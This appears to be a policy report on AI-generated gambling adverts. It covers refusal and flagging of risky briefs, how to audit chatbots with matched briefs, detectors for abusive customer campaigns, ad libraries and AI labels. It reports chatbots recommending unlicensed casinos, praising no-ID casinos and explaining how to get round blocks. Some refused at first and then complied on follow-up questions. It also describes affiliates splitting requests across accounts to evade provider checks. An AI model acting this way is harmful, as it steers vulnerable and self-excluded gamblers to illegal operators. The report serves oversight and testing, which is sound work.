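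When a licensed bookmaker asks for an advert, limiting what the model will write is the best response. Refusing would slow down a lawful business and probably wouldn't reduce gambling much, since the bookmaker has other ways to make an advert. Flagging every such request would overwhelm reviewers with lawful requests. The AI provider could check the bookmaker's licence in a public register when the bookmaker opens an account, and the model could decline to write claims such as "risk-free". Meta's *Developer Policies* already require written permission from anyone who wants to promote online gambling through its products. Will Prochaska of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads told Peigné and Portocarrero that the law should require technology platforms to check gambling operators before promoting them.

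A model should refuse to give such an advert a young-looking presenter and should offer an older one, which would cost the advertiser almost nothing. It can do this without knowing anything about the audience, because the presenter's apparent age is visible in the picture. Judging age from a face is imprecise, so aiming for someone who looks 35 would be safer than aiming for exactly 25, the British limit. A flag would come too late, because an affiliate can post the video within minutes. Advertisers in countries without such a rule would lose a little freedom, but an advert for adults hardly needs a 19-year-old's face.

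If a brief says that its audience has self-excluded through GamStop and asks for copy inviting them to bet, the model should refuse. No restriction on the copy would make a free-spin offer suitable for them. The provider should also flag the account, because the customer may have a list of such people and could remove the word "GamStop" and try again. The model should still write messages that tell people how to renew their exclusion.

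If a gambling operator requests only an email to "customers we haven't seen for three months", the request doesn't show whether any of them have self-excluded. Refusing would block ordinary marketing, so the AI provider should require the operator to confirm that it has checked the list against the self-exclusion register.

A cartoon style doesn't prove that a loot box advert is for children, since plenty of adults play cartoon games. Refusing on style alone would be hard to defend where the product is legal. The model can instead limit the work by adding a clear statement that the game sells random items, which most of the audited adverts lacked. If the brief says the audience is under 12, the model should refuse to write copy urging them to buy. OpenAI's ban on promoting age-restricted goods to minors might not cover this case, because most countries have no age limit for loot boxes. Flagging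 would be useful when a company keeps removing the disclosure.

A model should refuse by default to create a footballer's endorsement, because the player's name is in the request and few users who ask a general chatbot for one will have a contract. The provider can allow such requests from accounts that prove the player's consent, which turns the refusal into a limit. Flagging alone is too weak, since the fake Ronaldo video spread widely before Meta removed it.

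Gambling adverts raise issues beyond consent. Midnite labelled its Alexander-Arnold video as an AI parody, so it might have complied with the likeness rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The ASA still ruled against it because Alexander-Arnold appeals to children. A provider could reasonably refuse to depict any active football star in a gambling advert.

### Where each response belongs

The five briefs suggest dividing responsibility according to who holds the relevant information. The model can judge features that appear in the request or the finished advert, such as a young face, a famous name or a stated audience of self-excluded people, and these can justify a refusal. Facts about the audience, the licence and the placement call for limits or flags at the account or platform level. A provider can look up a licence, an advertising platform has its users' registered ages, and only operators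 can check a mailing list against GamStop.

Giving a model more information can change how it responds. *MinorBench* (2025) sent six models 299 prompts unsuitable for children, under four different system prompts (standing instructions written by a developer). GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the 299 under one system prompt and 97.0% under another. Instructions don't work equally well on every model, and a smaller one derived from DeepSeek's R1 never refused more than 22.4%. Still, an operator's account could include a standing instruction about its country and audience, which the model could apply to every request.

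The division also shifts as models do more of the work. A model that only writes a headline knows little about who will see it. A model that runs the whole campaign as an agent may choose the age settings and open the customer list. It would then know who the audience is, and have the same reason to refuse as if the brief had stated it.

A serious objection to dividing the work in this way is that how visible a problem is has little to do with how much harm it does. Sky Betting's email to self-excluded customers offered 100 free spins, and a model would have had no reason to refuse to write it. The same model would refuse a presenter who looked 19, which is probably much less harmful than sending that offer to people who are trying to stop gambling. Dishonest advertisers would also learn to leave out the incriminating words, so refusals would mostly catch careless ones.

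Refusing more requests wouldn't solve this unless models refused all bonus offers, because a model can't tell from the words "100 free spins" whether a reader is self-excluded. A provider could openly refuse all bonus offers if it thought they did enough harm. Otherwise, most of the protection has to come from account checks, which cost more than refusals and require providers to ask their customers awkward questions. If a provider only trained its model to refuse young-looking presenters, famous footballers and copy openly aimed at self-excluded people, it would look careful in a test, but its model would still have written Sky Betting's email.

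## How could anyone check what models and advertisers do?

Testing whether a model refuses requests can miss some of the most harmful campaigns, so auditors need to check what the model will produce, what campaigns the provider's customers run with it, and which adverts reach people. Anyone with an account can test a model, but only the provider can see everything its customers ask for, and advertising platforms hold most of the data on who saw an advert.

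### Testing a model with matched briefs

Suppose a tester asks a model for a text message in which a licensed British bookmaker offers customers aged 25 and over £30 in free bets on Saturday's match. The tester then sends three more versions of the brief, each with one change: the recipients are 15-year-old fans, the recipients have joined GamStop, or the bookmaker's only licence is from Curaçao. Because everything else stays the same, any difference between the replies too large to be chance must come from that change. Solarova and colleagues used the same logic when they paired minor and adult accounts on TikTok.

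Models can answer the same request differently each time, so the tester has to run every brief more than once. Ten basic briefs, each in four versions and five languages, make 200 prompts, and running each prompt ten times produces 2,000 replies. Native speakers should adapt the briefs, because a German version has to name Oasis, the German self-exclusion scheme, where the British one names GamStop.

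The unchanged briefs are lawful, so they show how often the model refuses work it should accept. Without these controls, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The tester should also add lawful requests that look suspicious, such as a message explaining how to renew a GamStop exclusion or a news article about how unlicensed casinos find customers.

The tester must decide what counts as a failure before reading any replies, since it is tempting to change the criteria afterwards. When testing a chatbot's answers to gamblers, it makes sense to score separately whether a reply names an unlicensed operator, praises it, or explains how to get round a block. The March 2026 chatbot test found all three. Peigné and Portocarrero report that one Meta AI reply called casinos without identity checks the "Holy Grail!", and that chatbots explained how to use software to reach unlicensed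 sites. Separate scores let readers judge whether a list of casinos with a warning attached is "factual information", as OpenAI put it.

At least two people should score each reply without knowing which model wrote it. Even trained scorers disagree. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the labels that platforms put on AI-made posts, pairs of researchers sorted 450 posts using a detailed written guide. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.59 and 0.69 on the main questions. A small difference between two models means little if scorers can't agree on what counts as praising a casino.

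Scoring takes the most work. If two people each scored 2,000 replies at two minutes a reply, they would need about 133 hours in total. Generating 2,000 still images would cost about $140 at the Google price quoted earlier, and 2,000 15-second videos about $3,000. A university, a newspaper or a regulator could afford any of these tests.

### What a small sample can show

In the unconfirmed counts from the March chatbot test, Meta AI recommended unlicensed casinos in 27 of 30 replies and ChatGPT in 22 of 30. With so few replies, the true failure rates are uncertain. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 74% to 97% for Meta AI and about 56% to 86% for ChatGPT. Both chatbots fail often, but the intervals overlap, so ChatGPT may not be any better.

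Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two chatbots are equally bad. It is better to compare them directly, and on that comparison two equally bad chatbots would differ by at least this much in about 18% of such tests. A tester would need about 80 replies from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of confirming a real gap of this size.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would complete 300 independent runs without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so zero failures in 300 runs is good evidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A provider that receives 100,000 such requests could still have up to about 1,000 failures.

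That calculation assumes 300 independent replies, but ten runs of the same brief tend to produce similar ones. If 30 briefs are run ten times each and replies to the same brief have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 replies carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 5%. Writing more briefs is usually better than running each one more often.

By the same arithmetic, a model that refuses 15 of 300 lawful control requests probably has a true wrongful refusal rate of between 3% and 8%.

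Testers who make too many comparisons can also find differences that aren't there. Testing three changed features in five languages takes 15 comparisons. If the features made no difference and the tester accepted a 5% risk of a false positive on each comparison, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54%. The tester should therefore name the main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up.

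### What a model test would miss

A good test needs follow-up questions, because a model that refuses at first may comply later. In the Dutch chatbot test, five assistants refused two research questions and supplied names on the third. A good test also needs briefs with the incriminating words removed, although a model that complies with such a vague brief hasn't clearly failed.

Results also go out of date when a provider updates its model or filters. Testers should record the model version, the date, the country and whether live search was on. Publishing every prompt helps others check the work, but it lets providers train their models on those prompts. Testers can publish half and keep the rest private for the next round.

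In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, making it the first chatbot in that tier (Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Services in this tier must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, and independent auditors review their work. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

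These audits can be strict. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But Scott and Jahangir also point out that the reports measure companies against the risks in the Act and don't establish whether users are safe. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a process for handling gambling questions without asking ChatGPT any. A matched test would fill that gap, and nothing prevents an auditor from running one.

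### Finding abusive campaigns among a provider's customers

Providers can look for abusive campaigns directly because they see their customers' requests. But most requests are harmless, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are part of an abusive campaign, such as adverts for an unlicensed casino or offers to self-excluded people. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 900 of the 1,000 abusive requests and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. At five minutes each, reviewing all 5,850 flags would take nearly 490 hours.

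| Requests checked | Abusive requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of every kind, 1% abusive | 900 of 1,000 | 4,950 | 15% |
| The same, with a stricter detector | 600 of 1,000 | 495 | 55% |
| 100,000 from declared gambling campaigns, 10% abusive | 9,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The stricter detector in the second row wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless requests, but it misses 40% of the abusive ones. Meta made an extreme version of this choice when it banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Such a rule bans very few honest advertisers but also misses many dishonest ones.

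Checking only declared gambling campaigns works better because abuse is more common among them. The 10% is an assumption, as no provider has published a real figure. This approach also misses every abusive campaign that isn't declared as gambling. If half of all abusive campaigns are declared as mobile games, as the fake Ronaldo advert might have been because it linked to Bubble Shooter, the detector catches at most 45% of the total.

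Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag. In the first row, one flag raises the chance that a request is abusive from 1% to 15%. If a second request from the same account is also flagged, and the detector's errors on the two requests are independent, the chance rises to about 77%. The errors would often be related, though, since a lawful bookmaker with an aggressive style would keep triggering the detector for the same reason. A provider should therefore use flags to decide which accounts a person reviews, and leave bans to that person.

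### Customer checks, logs and privacy

The licence check described in the previous section would stop careless operators, especially if the provider also compared the name in the register with the name on the payment card. It would work less well for affiliates, who may hold no licence and would have to name the operator they work for. A fraudster could also give a real bookmaker's licence number, so the provider would sometimes need to contact the bookmaker.

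Logs let someone check a campaign afterwards. A useful log would record the request, the output, the user account, the time, the model version and any human decision. In the case of Midnite's invented presenter, a log held by the AI provider would have been harder to dispute than the affiliate's own description of what it asked for.

The same logs can contain sensitive information. An operator might paste in a customer's betting history, and a person might tell a chatbot about debts they have hidden from their family. If a provider kept everything for years so that regulators could search it, a leak would expose the people the system was meant to protect. One compromise is to keep full records for flagged business accounts and only a digital fingerprint of other outputs, which would be enough to recognise an advert but not to reconstruct the conversation behind it.

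A regulator could start with an advert it has found and ask the provider which account made it. That would require a much narrower power than searching everybody's requests. Hidden marks in the file could show which provider to ask. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded AI-made posts from social media and found that platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still recognise content made with their own companies' models.

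Affiliates can get around much of this by splitting up their requests. An affiliate can use one account to request a cheerful man in a kitchen, another for a line about winning on Saturday, and a third for a translation into Dutch, then combine the results in ordinary editing software. Each request is harmless on its own. A provider can sometimes link accounts that share a payment card or an internet address, but it can't see requests made to its competitors or to open-weight models on people's own computers. An audit of customers is therefore best at finding businesses that run whole campaigns through one company's tools.

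### Searching public ad libraries

An ad library is a public, searchable record of the adverts a platform has run. EU law requires the largest platforms to keep one, and the loot box audits described earlier relied on Meta's. A researcher could look for illegal gambling adverts by searching for the name of each operator on a regulator's blacklist. Searching is free, but checking 1,574 adverts, the number in the Belgian loot box audit, would take one person about 52 hours at two minutes each.

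Advert libraries are more useful when they show where an advert leads, because a casino can change its name more easily than it can hide its sign-up page. In December 2025 TikTok made binding commitments to the European Commission to publish each advert in full, including its links, and to update its library within 24 hours. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*, TikTok will also publish advertisers' targeting criteria and the gender, age group and country of the users reached.

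On the same day the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its advert library was opaque and unreliable (Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X has since promised better search, more information about each advert and automated access. Outside auditors will check the changes, although the board of national regulators thought the audit plans were too weak (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)).

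Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and a partner organisation used these records to find 4,215 adverts on Meta's platforms for 15 "nudifier" services, which use AI to make fake nude pictures. Meta had already deleted many, but 163 were still running shortly before publication. After Meta blocked adverts for one of the websites, Indicator found that the same operator had run 330 more through other pages and accounts. An unlicensed casino could do the same, so a count of its adverts based on known accounts would be too low.

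Meta publishes an advert's reach only for the EU and Britain. American researchers can therefore see that a prediction market advert ran, but not how many 18-year-olds saw it. Even the European figures use the ages users gave when they signed up, which many children falsify.

The libraries also leave out unpaid posts, where much influencer promotion appears. Gordons' *ASA and CAP Publish 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports an ASA analysis in which nearly one in four Instagram posts and one in six TikTok posts were adverts, and 34% of those adverts carried no disclosure. Finding such posts requires software that monitors the accounts that publish them, or test accounts like those in the TikTok audit.

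### How the British regulator scans adverts

The ASA now automates some of this monitoring. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects paid adverts and influencer posts, and AI models pick out those that may break a rule. It scanned 28 million adverts in 2024, ten times as many as the year before, and nearly 60 million in 2025. According to RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*, proactive work took up 45% of the ASA's regulatory resources by the end of 2025, up from 5% in 2012.

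Every month, the system checks more than 10,000 paid online gambling adverts by licensed British operators against all the gambling rules. An AI agent looks for problems and searches earlier rulings for similar cases, and the ASA's staff decide whether to act. The ASA's *All eyes on the World Cup*, published during the 2026 tournament, reports that the ASA had acted on 17 gambling adverts found this way since January.

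In an earlier sweep, between July and November 2025, the system captured about 13,000 alcohol and gambling adverts, and software found faces in 4,841 of them. The software flagged anyone who might be under 30, and experts then judged whether the person looked under 25. The five-year margin makes sense because missing a 19-year-old is worse than having an expert check an advert unnecessarily. The ASA found that 0.4% of the gambling adverts with faces clearly broke the age rule and another 3.4% might have. Its totals imply about 1,900 gambling adverts with faces, of which seven or eight were clear breaches, all by one advertiser. Software that judges apparent age should also work on AI-generated presenters, since they have no real age.

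These rates are very low, but they cover the advertisers with the most to lose. The monthly scans cover only licensed operators, so they miss the fake celebrity adverts and the casinos outside GamStop, and can't show how many illegal gambling adverts British people see. The monthly figure also covers paid adverts, while most of the problem adverts in the sweep were unpaid posts.

The ASA also has not published how many breaches its AI misses. Its staff could estimate this by checking a random sample of the adverts the system passed. If they checked 300 and found no breaches, as many as 1% of the passed adverts could still break the rules, or about 100 of the 10,000 scanned each month. That would be far more than the 17 the ASA acted on in about half a year. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, staff would need to check about 3,000 adverts and find no breaches.

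### What researchers can ask platforms for

Ad libraries can't show whether delivery software concentrates betting adverts on people with gambling problems, because that requires data about individual viewers. A platform's records show who saw betting adverts, what the software predicted and who clicked. If researchers could add information on who has a gambling problem, these records could help test the earlier assumption that people at risk respond five times as often as others.

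The Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to such data. They can ask a platform directly for public data, or apply to a national regulator for access to data that isn't public. The second route matters more here, and it is slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about advertising transparency (European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026)). Four months later they had approved none, according to conference notes by the media researcher Axel Bruns (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

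The conditions are demanding. Researchers must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interests, have a data protection plan and secure systems, and show that they can't get the data elsewhere. The project must concern a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger such as harm to minors. Most of these conditions are reasonable safeguards for records that could reveal who has a gambling problem. But researchers must apply separately for each platform, so a study that compares Instagram with TikTok needs two applications, and the Irish regulator handles most of the large platforms.

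Public data can also be hard to get. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaking their duty to give researchers access. Britain is outside the EU scheme, and an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that British researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

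### How often do AI labels appear?

Some generators attach a signal to each file they make. The signal can be hidden text stored with the file (metadata), a signed record of how the file was made, or an invisible watermark in the picture. Platforms read these signals when deciding what to label. If this worked reliably, anyone could count AI-made gambling adverts.

Indicator posted AI-made pictures and videos on five platforms in two tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten popular tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They also searched those platforms for posts about topics such as war, floods and politics, and identified the deepfakes by eye.

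| Test | What it checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 AI-made posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI-made files, on the same platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of AI-made files | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes found in public posts | 33% |

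Labelling of the test uploads has improved, particularly on Instagram, which labelled 14 of 17 in September. But platforms still miss signals they could read. Neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled OpenAI's files, which carried several kinds of signal.

The last row matters more for gambling, because it covers posts by people who may not want a label. Two-thirds of those deepfakes had no label, and the median deepfake in the study had 160,000 views. The sample is small, so the true share with a label could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers counted only fakes they could recognise, so the most convincing ones are missing. None of the tests covered paid adverts or gambling.

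Paid adverts have separate labels, which are easy to overlook. Since June 2026 Meta has detected adverts made with other companies' AI tools, using the same industry signals, and listed the result under "About this ad" in a menu (Pavón (2025), in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta’s Ads Products*). Google added a similar panel in July. It fills in the panel automatically for adverts made with its own tools, but relies on advertisers to declare those made with other AI tools (Sharma (2026), in *Expanding AI transparency in ads*). An unlicensed casino has no reason to declare AI use, and even a licensed bookmaker may hesitate if a label reduces clicks.

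A count based on labels would therefore need a large correction. If a researcher found 100 labelled gambling adverts and platforms label between 33% and 61% of AI-made content, the true number would be between about 160 and 300. That range assumes that AI-made gambling adverts are labelled at least as often as other AI-made posts. The platforms' own totals don't help, because they don't show how much AI-made content there is overall. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-made in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear if this was all the AI-made content on the platform.

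Platforms could make AI labels more useful to auditors at little cost by adding them to ad libraries as a searchable field. A regulator could then list every labelled casino advert in a country within minutes. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the data feeds platforms offer to researchers leave out the label, so they had to collect it from the pages themselves.

### Messages that leave no public record

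Ad libraries don't include emails, texts or app notifications, though the best trial evidence of harm concerns these messages. Regulators can inspect operators' mailing lists, but only those of licensed companies. Recipients can also volunteer the messages they receive. Bruns's notes recommend this kind of data donation as a supplement to official data access.

A panel of people on GamStop could reveal offers that should never have been sent. Sky Betting's free-spins email went to 41,395 self-excluded customers. If they had all been on today's GamStop register of 614,738 people, they would be about 7% of it, and a random panel of 300 would receive about 20 copies on average. The panel would also pick up offers from unlicensed casinos, which no British regulator can inspect. Volunteers wouldn't be a random sample, though. Asking people who are trying to stop gambling to read betting offers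 could also harm them, so software would have to forward the messages and delete them before the volunteers saw them.
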